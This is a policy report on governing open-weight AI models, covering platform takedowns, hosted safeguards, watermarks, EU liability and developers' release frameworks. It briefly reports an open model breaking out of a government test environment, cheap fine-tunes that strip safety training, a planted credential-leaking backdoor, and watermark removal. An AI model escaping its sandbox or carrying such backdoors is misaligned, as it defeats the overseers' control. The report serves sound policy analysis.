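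Some of the second rule's advantage is artificial, because it marks models as restricted when their developers' intentions are unknown. Labels also can't show whether users follow them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that rights holders who need compliance back up the licence with contracts or gated access (control over who can download the file).

### What download platforms can remove

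Hugging Face can make people log in and accept terms before they download a model, and it lets publishers approve each request. It can also delete a model or close an uploader's account. GitHub, which mostly stores code, and ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models, can also delete what they store. Platforms can impose these sanctions without a court's permission.

A platform can see what people upload but not what they do with a download, so it is best placed to act against derivatives made for misuse. Tse and colleagues divide the potential users of frontier open-weight models into four groups, ranging from ordinary users who don't modify weights to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. Uploaders often advertise such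 models as "uncensored", so they are easy to find, and deleting them would force each user to remove the safeguards themselves.

Thousands of these models are still available, which suggests that platforms tolerate most of them. One reason may be that honest people use them too. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that commercial vendors regularly refuse to help with security tests even when the system's owner has given written permission.

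Deleting a model from a hosting platform doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name or on a platform in another country. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, stopping downloads can still slow the model's spread, and the developer can offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner.

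Commentators disagree about how much this achieves. Tech Policy Press argues that criminals would have to get an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban could reach both. But someone who already has the file and suitable hardware needs neither. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access only moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Both could be partly right, because a takedown probably reduces the number of users and makes the remaining ones harder to find. This is worthwhile if most of the danger comes from casual users, but not if it comes from a few capable groups that authorities were already watching.

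### Companies that run models for others

Companies that host open models for customers have more control over their use, because the largest models are expensive to run. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a frontier open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Most users of such a model will therefore pay a host to run it.

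A host can meet all four conditions for its own customers. Its terms of service set the rules, filters detect breaches, and it can close accounts as a sanction. Many of these filters are classifiers, small models that score how dangerous a text is. Customer checks, which banks call "know your customer", identify the responsible party by linking each account to a real person or company through identity documents, payment details and questions about intended use.

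Not all hosts use these powers. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosts (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) and found no description of a compulsory safety classifier that checks every request and answer. Where classifiers were available, customers generally had to set them up or call them separately. A host may have safeguards that its documentation doesn't describe. But an attacker can look for the most permissive host, so strict controls at four of the five would be little help if the fifth had none.

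An attacker who rents chips and installs the model themselves is harder to monitor. The cloud company knows who is paying, but it normally sees only that the chips are busy, not what the model writes. Governments could require cloud companies to monitor more closely, but this would take some privacy from honest customers. Mishcon de Reya says lawyers use open models for material that has to stay on their own systems, including classified and privileged documents. Monitoring that let cloud companies read attackers' prompts would also let them read these lawyers' prompts.

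### Tracing text and models back to their source

When no host is involved, investigators may still have text that a model wrote or a copy of the model. Developers can mark both in advance, but the marks identify different things.

| Technique | What it identifies | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic signature | The exact file and who published it | Any change to the file |
| Watermark in the weights | Text written by a particular model | Enough fine-tuning, or merging with an unmarked model |
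| Fingerprint | The original model behind a derivative | Deliberate effort to hide the connection |

#### Signatures

To sign a model, the publisher computes a short code from the file and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that their copy produces the same code. Changing even one weight changes the code.

Signatures protect people against doctored copies of the models they download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Alibaba model. A particular trigger made the model leak the user's project credentials. A signature from Alibaba would reveal that somebody had changed the file, but it wouldn't help trace whoever changed it, since they could publish their version unsigned.

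#### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text. In one common method, a secret key puts a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green list", which changes with each word, and the model slightly favours words on the list. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 50 will be green by chance. If a detector with the key counts 90, the result is very unlikely to be chance, because it is more than six standard deviations above the expected number.

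Private users can leave out a preference that hosts add during generation, so Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested methods that put the pattern into the weights instead in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025). For the method described above, they trained Llama 2 7B to imitate watermarked text until it favoured green words without the added preference. They then made common modifications to the model and measured how much of its text the detector still recognised when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text.

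| Change to the model | Share of text recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
| Half of the weights removed | 98–100% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics for 2,500 steps | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text for 2,500 steps | 22% |

These are ordinary modifications, and an attacker trying to remove the watermark could probably weaken it further. More thorough training helps somewhat. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small, older model on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked text instead of 40 million, the detector recognised 84% of its text after 2,500 steps of general fine-tuning, up from 73%. They warn that this would be expensive for a large model and might not work as well. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) proposes a method for helping watermarks survive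 merges, and treats merging with the unmarked original as close to the worst case. The 50% result may therefore understate how well watermarks survive typical merges, but fine-tuning remains a problem.

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model. Everyone downloads the same weights with the same pattern, so a watermarked scam email could have come from anyone with a copy. At the setting used in the test, the detector would also wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 human-written emails. A stricter setting would reduce these errors but miss more watermarked text.

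#### Fingerprints

Fingerprints are more useful for finding out where a derivative came from. A developer can train a model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected copy the same question. Investigators who have the copy's weights can also compare them with those of known models. Tse and colleagues say these methods make anonymous misuse harder, though people can defeat them with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting download platforms to adopt them.

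A developer could query a company's product for a fingerprint, use the result to show that the company is selling a derivative in breach of its licence, and sue. Fingerprinting doesn't help against a criminal running a copy on a laptop, because the developer can't query that copy.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Tracing a harmful model to the person who modified it is useful only if the law makes that person responsible. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of very large-scale harm).

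Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model should normally count as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

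#### A five-minute fine-tune

RUSI reports that the research group Palisade Research removed Llama 3 8B's safety training in around five minutes on a single chip, for less than a dollar. Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. A leading AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a five-minute fine-tune on one chip uses about 3 × 10¹⁷. The fine-tune would have to be about 800,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

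By this measure, somebody who strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result doesn't become a provider. The number is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards of a much more capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that takes. But somebody who relies on the guideline when modifying a model this way would expect to have no duties.

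The threshold spares the many small companies that fine-tune models on their own documents, but it measures the effort behind a change rather than the danger, and removing safeguards takes hardly any effort. A better rule could exempt small modifications unless their main purpose is to remove safeguards. Authorities would still have to identify the modifier, who may have uploaded the model from outside the EU under a false name.

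#### Suing for damage

People harmed by a model may also be able to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends using the same logic to hold commercial distributors of open-weight models proportionately responsible for harms they could have foreseen.

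Such a rule would leave out many modifiers, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company selling a chatbot built on a stripped model would therefore be easier to sue than a hobbyist who stripped the model and posted it for free. It is also unclear how a court would divide blame among the original developer, the modifier and the person who used the model to do harm. Tse and colleagues call responsibility for harmful modifications an open question.

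#### What companies that deploy open models must supply

A company that builds an open model into its product is easy to identify, and in October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for such companies. According to Help Net Security, they advise companies to supply several controls themselves:

- Check the file's signature before testing how the model behaves, and record a missing signature as an unresolved risk.
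- Filter requests and answers, and limit who can use the model and how often.
- Have people oversee its work.
- Watch for new variants, newly reported weaknesses and changes to the repositories that distribute the model.

The advice to check the signature before anything else follows from the backdoor experiment, since a doctored model can behave normally until it encounters its trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia want companies to run filters separately from the model because updating a filter is faster than retraining the weights.

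Both companies earn money when customers run open models on their chips or cloud services, so it suits them to leave the safety work to the customer. Their advice is still sound, because only the customer can run these controls on its own machines. But the guidance is voluntary, so a careless company has no reason to follow it unless regulators, customers or the threat of a lawsuit provide one.

### Whether investigators can reach a private copy

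Police investigating a crime that involves a hosted model can ask the host for records, but they can't do this for a private copy because it has no host. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to highly capable open models before their use in serious crime becomes routine.

The UK's main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets authorities intercept communications and obtain records about them. These powers work poorly when a model runs on a laptop, because the user's requests never leave the machine. The Act also covers "equipment interference", in which investigators with a warrant hack into a suspect's device. This could in principle reveal the use of a private copy, and so could seizing the laptop in an ordinary search, provided the suspect kept the conversations. Both methods require police to have a suspect already, so existing powers can help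 prove that a suspect used a model but are little use for discovering misuse.

### Careless users, businesses and criminals

Careless users don't set out to cause harm. One might download a derivative to answer health questions without realising that somebody has removed its safeguards. These users probably won't read a licence, but they tend to accept whatever settings a model comes with. The UK AI Security Institute considers filters published with a model useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Platforms can also protect careless users by deleting derivatives whose safeguards have been removed or by showing a warning before the download.

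Limits on use are easiest to enforce against ordinary businesses. They have a reputation, money and customers to lose, so licences, contracts and liability all affect what they do. They often struggle to find out which rules apply to a model that several other people have already modified. Compulsory licence declarations and signed files would help them comply more than heavier penalties would.

Determined criminals ignore licences and can remove a watermark by fine-tuning the model. Enforcement works against them mainly when they need something from a company, such as a hosted model, rented chips or a place to publish a modified model. Customer checks are therefore most useful for the largest models, which few criminals can afford to run on their own hardware. A criminal who downloads a model small enough to run on a laptop needs nothing more from a company, so the police have to rely on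 evidence of the crime itself, such as fraud or a computer break-in.

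## How developers decide whether to release weights

A release threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer withholds a model's weights. A capability threshold might be a score on a set of hacking tasks, which the developer can measure before release. A risk threshold concerns harm, such as deaths from cyberattacks, so whether a model exceeds it also depends on who would use the model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

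If a developer doesn't state its risk threshold before testing, it can pick one that the finished model already meets. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for when to publish weights. One company can therefore publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Why the threshold should be lower for open weights

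A hosted model can have more dangerous abilities than an open-weight one without doing more harm, because the host blocks some misuse. Hypothetically, if a developer will accept at most 20 serious incidents a year from a model, and a host's controls prevent 90% of incidents, the developer could host a model that would otherwise cause up to 200 a year.

- The hosted model may be dangerous enough to cause 200 incidents without controls, because 200 × 10% = 20.
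- The open-weight model has no such controls, so it may be dangerous enough to cause only 20.

If the controls prevented only half of the incidents, the limit for the hosted model would fall from 200 to 40. How far apart the two thresholds should be therefore depends on how well hosts' controls work. Bengio and colleagues found that people who try to get around those controls still often succeed.

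An open-weight threshold also needs a margin for error. A host that has set its limit too high can tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw published weights. The developer must also predict what the model could do after others retrain it, which is harder than testing the version on its own servers. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold at a lower measured capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They add that the open-weight threshold could later rise if people who use open models work together to find and reduce the dangers.

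### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is an attempt to set thresholds specifically for open weights. It has four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** means where people run the model and under what rules and oversight. With open weights, this could be a bank's monitored servers or a criminal's laptop.
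- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** means what the model can contribute to a harmful act. For open weights, the developer should measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, with particular attention to abilities without which an attack would fail.
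- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. Suppose an open model can break into company networks that run outdated software. The same model may be over the threshold while most companies still run that software and under it once they have updated.

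The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after somebody strips the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems afterwards |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding whether to publish |
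| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The red lines come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control.

The developer of a closed model can run it in the yellow zone indefinitely behind identity checks and filters. These measures stop working once the weights are public, so an open-weight developer must at least withhold unrestricted access to the weights while the model stays in this zone.

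#### What the framework leaves to judgement

Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions. They give no scale for measuring any of them and no rule for weighing a dangerous ability against strong defences, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept this and expect developers to reach different conclusions, partly because some tolerate more risk than others.

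The resilience criterion is especially hard to apply. According to Tse and colleagues, the same capability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But anyone in the world can download published weights, so a developer can't limit a release to one society. The framework permits a cautious developer to judge a release by the least prepared country the model could plausibly harm, which might rule out many releases, and a lenient developer to judge it by its own country.

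It is also unclear how a model gets from the yellow zone to full publication. Delaying release helps only if something changes in the meantime, for instance if defenders repair the flaws the model could exploit, or if tests show that it is less dangerous than its developer feared. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. But a developer can complete an evaluation without getting a reassuring result, and Tse and colleagues don't name a result that would have stopped the release.

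### Meta's levels and Thinking Machines' stages

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific. Meta has written a set of scenarios that could end in catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills making a known biological weapon, and it rates each frontier model by how much the model could contribute to them:

- A model is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't contribute substantially to any scenario. Meta may deploy it.
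- A model is "high" if deploying it could contribute substantially. Meta must first add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially, or if its deployment would make a scenario possible that nothing else does and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta may continue development only if the risk stays within acceptable levels.

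Meta's tests depend on how it plans to release the model. For a closed model, testers consider attackers who can only send it requests. If Meta might publish the weights, testers must also consider attackers who can retrain the model, so they train it in specific dangerous skills to estimate the most such an attacker could achieve. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk as a hosted service and high risk if its weights are published. Since nobody has yet built safeguards that withstand determined retraining, a high rating for a planned open release should in practice mean that Meta doesn't publish the weights.

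For hacking, Meta gives figures. The testers begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allow the model ten attempts at each. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta rates it as high until harder tests are complete. This first test is deliberately sensitive. A model with only a 13% chance of solving a challenge in one attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten:

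1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The model keeps the high rating if it passes the harder tests, for example by completing an attack on a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

Meta's standard for biological safeguards looks weaker. Its illustrative minimum for deploying a model rated above moderate includes refusing or safely answering 80% of the dangerous requests in one test, and 40% when testers use common tricks to get around the refusals. Meta says it may require more of riskier models. Even a perfect score would give little assurance that an open-weight release is safe, because users can remove the refusals.

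Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision. The company promises to publish a report on each frontier release with the test results, the risk level and its reasons. This improves on its earlier practice. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had recently published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment under its framework at the time.

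*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes a series of release stages instead of fixed levels. The company would first let a limited group, including defenders, use a hosted model, then open monitored access to the public, and eventually publish the weights if the evidence supported it. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported. It concedes that this is "not a complete release standard", because it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify the next stage or what should stop the process.

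Thinking Machines published two models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It tested both internally, had four outside organisations test Inkling before release, and retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This standard becomes more permissive each time another company publishes a stronger model. Meta's standard is more stable because its hacking scenarios compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Thinking Machines' tampering test also seems to have been milder than the one Meta prescribes. Thinking Machines removed the models' refusals but, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, doesn't describe training them in dangerous skills.

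Thinking Machines gave outsiders less to check than they might have expected. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called its model card, the document that describes a model and its testing, much shorter than he was used to from American AI companies. The company also has a commercial interest in its proposed stages on the path to open weights, one of which is hosted fine-tuning. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is concentrating on customization, and its product Tinker lets people fine-tune models on its servers. The hosted stage makes sense for safety, since the company can monitor users and cut them off, but it also brings customers to Tinker.

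### What developers have done

Some developers have delayed releasing a model's weights, some have weakened the model, and some have not released the weights of their best models at all.

| Developer | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delayed gpt-oss for more testing, then published the weights | July–August 2025 |
| Meta | Began closing its flagship models while publishing smaller ones | From 2025 |
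| Thinking Machines | Held Inkling-Small until testing was complete, then published it | July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Gave security partners GLM-5.3 first, then published the weights | August 2026 |
| Tencent | Reduced Hy4's hacking ability before release | November 2026 |
| Moonshot | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | By November 2026 |
| Alibaba | Kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model | By November 2026 |

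#### Delays

OpenAI concluded from extra tests that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible on its face but object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without outside oversight, and on a comparison with other models that shifts as those models improve. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. If only one developer delays a release, the public may therefore gain very little time.

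Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for more. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

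These warnings are the most useful part of the delay, because they let people fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. But two weeks is too short for organisations that install updates only once a month.

Z.ai had also created some of the danger itself by deliberately training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. In the company's own results, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai defended the release as "an open shield" for defenders but acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the weights.

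OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai all published the weights after their delays. Their tests may have been lenient, or the models may have added little risk. It would be easier to tell which if the companies had said beforehand what test results would make them withhold the weights.

#### Weaker models and withheld weights

Tencent and Moonshot did the opposite of Z.ai and reduced their models' hacking ability. The reduction will be harder to undo if they left hacking material out of the training data than if they only retrained the finished models. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

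Kimi K3.1 Pro still led most of the benchmarks in Amazon's comparison of open models, so Moonshot's changes can't have greatly damaged its general ability. This is encouraging for developers who fear that a safer model will lose customers. But programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear how much hacking ability Moonshot removed.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its new flagship gives stronger protection, because the company can filter requests to the model and close accounts. It also has a larger downside, because Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, and the people who run and adapt them can't do so with the new flagship.

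Meta began to pull back from open release in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open models, delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth. Meta also suggested that it might not publish its future "superintelligence" models, citing "novel safety concerns". Since then it has kept its flagship models closed and published smaller ones.

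### Models that help with harmful tasks

Chinese developers were cautious about releasing weights in late 2026, but their models had readily helped testers that summer. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public service. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Z.ai could have filtered these requests, so the loss of control that comes with open weights doesn't explain this result.

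Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach shows why a developer might allow some hacking requests. It is a weaker reason to answer every dangerous biology request, because few people need such answers urgently and a mistake could kill many more.

Z.ai had also published GLM-5.2 without reporting how well the model could hack, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the weights came out. That was too late to affect the release, though the findings could still help defenders prepare. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 a month later was clearly better.

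Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It ranked Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the best American models, based partly on an attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it got about halfway on average. The American models, tested with their hosts' safeguards switched off, nearly finished.

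Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ding and Anderson add that Kimi K3 broke out of one of the UK institute's test environments, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

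TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights. Under Meta's framework, a model would be high-risk if it could complete a realistic network attack without setting off alarms. Kimi K3 succeeded once in a simulation that didn't test its ability to avoid detection, so the result can't show whether it would meet that standard. But the result is close enough to justify more testing before publication, and the planned schedule left four days for it.

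### Safety, commercial and political motives

Withholding a dangerous model protects people whatever the developer's motive, but the motive helps predict what the developer will do next. A company that withheld a model for profit or to satisfy its government may release an equally dangerous one if its market or government policy changes.

Timing is some of the best evidence of developers' motives. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking ability before releasing it the following month, as one would expect of a company that wanted to keep selling abroad. Safety may have mattered too. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event that month that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

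Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 came two months before the proposal, so it wasn't a response to it. Other political pressure may have influenced the decision, since Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to draw attention to a model it presented as nearly the best in the world at hacking. The warnings to affected organisations are better evidence of concern for safety than the delay, because they took work and helped people who weren't customers.

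Alibaba's motives are the hardest to separate. The Chinese proposal could also restrict the overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading", and publishing weights makes a model available overseas immediately. Keeping the weights also means anyone who wants the full flagship has to get it through Alibaba. Safety, politics or revenue alone could have led the company to the same choice. The political aim may have little to do with protecting the public. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats hacking ability as a strategic asset.

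In OpenAI's case, safety and commercial interest also supported the same decision. AI Frontiers notes that the company approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. A weaker open model is safer to publish and takes fewer customers away from the paid one. But OpenAI also used time and computing power to test gpt-oss by training it to do harm, and it published the results. Commercial interest alone wouldn't have required either step, so safety was probably part of the decision.

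Meta's framework could help outsiders check the company's motives in future. If Meta withholds the weights of a model that would be rated only moderate risk as an open release, catastrophic risk can't be the main reason. The framework allows such decisions, since it says Meta may also consider factors outside the framework's scope. The reports Meta has promised would help outsiders notice these cases, provided they give the risk rating for an open release as well as for a hosted one.

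### Opening models only behind the frontier

OpenAI, Meta and now Alibaba keep their most capable models closed and release the weights of weaker ones. AI Frontiers described this in August 2025 as an unspoken consensus among AI companies. Many other developers also release models that trail the frontier, but this doesn't show restraint, because they have no better models to withhold. Thinking Machines, for example, says its Inkling models are not among the most capable.

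The case for delaying an open release is that months of experience with closed models make it less risky. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and lets hosts see how people try to misuse models of that strength. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open models catch up. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the warning comes from a government body that sells no models. Delaying release also preserves most of the benefits of openness, since a hospital or a university can still download a model that was among the best a few months earlier.

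Its main weakness is that, like any relative standard, it permits more danger as closed models improve. Thinking Machines notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser in April 2026. Once closed developers have stronger models, the practice would allow the release of an open model with that ability, even if people had not finished fixing the flaws.

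The practice also gives no protection if an open developer catches up and releases its weights anyway. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to catching up, at least in Z.ai's own tests. Three days after its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The report adds that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be smaller than the warnings imply. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a benchmark where the best closed models managed it about half the time. Brockman's warning should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI competes with Z.ai. But Kimi K3's results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically for such work.

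#### The objection that the risk is unproven

AI Frontiers argues that developers and governments shouldn't hold open models back because of dangers that nobody has demonstrated. It says powerful open models should be allowed by default and restricted only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Risk estimates should account for the probability and size of the harm, and for how confident people are in the estimate. The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report found that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders was unclear, as was its real-world effect on making pandemic viruses. Society also has protections that don't depend on the model, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials.

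AI Frontiers weighs this uncertain danger against a more predictable harm from keeping the best models closed. Everyone who needs them would have to rent them from a few companies and could not inspect or adapt them. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, which suggests how much experimentation closed models might prevent.

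This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, at least for hacking. Since then, security companies have documented attacks run largely by AI agents that use DeepSeek's models, and government testers have watched an open model complete a simulated network attack by itself. The evidence on biology is still thin, but waiting for proof is most dangerous there, because the proof could be an epidemic that someone caused using a model nobody can recall. Özcan and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that people may discover only after a release that they have crossed a dangerous threshold.

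That reply can't justify withholding weights forever. If no amount of harmless experience counts as evidence of safety, a developer could use the same argument against every future release. The developer needs to say what test result would persuade it to publish. The length of the delay also matters. A hospital loses little by waiting four months for an open model as good as today's best closed one, so the concern about dependence raised in AI Frontiers applies mainly to a gap that never closes.

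The two sides reach different conclusions, but both accept some outside testing. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside tests before a release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. Tse and colleagues want outside audits of open models that surpass the closed frontier. The two sides disagree about what to do if the tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish the weights, while Tse and colleagues' framework would probably put the model in the yellow zone until there was more evidence.

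## The case for and against self-regulation

When a developer's safety tests are inconclusive, the developer usually decides whether to publish the weights. This is self-regulation, in which developers write and enforce their own rules, individually or as an industry. Supporters argue that nobody else understands the models as well or can react as quickly. Critics reply that a developer profits from a release while other people suffer most of the harm.

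### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Self-regulation differs from other kinds of regulation in who writes the rules and who can punish a breach.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who can punish a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | A company or its industry | The same company or industry | Meta's framework for releasing models |
| Co-regulation | Mostly the industry | The state | The US National Electrical Code, which a private association writes and states adopt as law |
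| Direct regulation | The state | The state | Speed limits |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can therefore fine a company for breaking rules that the company wrote, which makes this co-regulation rather than pure self-regulation. But companies can still choose weak rules. Meta, for example, wrote its own framework, judges whether a model meets it and can change it at any time.

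An industry group might set a joint standard, such as a hacking test that every member's models must pass before release. This is self-regulation as long as only the other members can punish a company that ignores the test, for instance by expelling it. It becomes co-regulation if a government makes the test compulsory.

The White House accord of September 2026 is self-regulation that the government encourages, though it is harder to classify because President Trump signed it alongside the leaders of six companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that each company designs its own controls and that the government announced no way of enforcing them.

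### The argument for leaving it to developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, including what data they used and what their tests found. They can also retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing the weights. But developers don't have the same advantage in judging how well hospitals or DNA suppliers could cope with misuse. Government testers can also learn a lot about a model if they get access before its release, as they did with Kimi K3.

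Developers can also revise their rules quickly. Meta is on the second version of its framework, while the US Congress has yet to agree on a law. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. A law with detailed test scores could become obsolete too. But companies can loosen their own rules just as quickly.

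Supporters also expect developers to act carefully to protect their reputations, since a company that causes a disaster may lose customers and investors. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Both companies have something to lose, although the threat comes from courts as well as from public opinion.

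Reputation is a weaker constraint on open-weight developers. A criminal may use a derivative of a model under a different name, or leave no evidence of which model they used. The victims were probably never the developer's customers, so they can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

The remaining argument is that early law may be worse than no law. Legislators may choose the wrong thing to measure. The EU's computing threshold for modified models, for example, would exempt a five-minute fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, also warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

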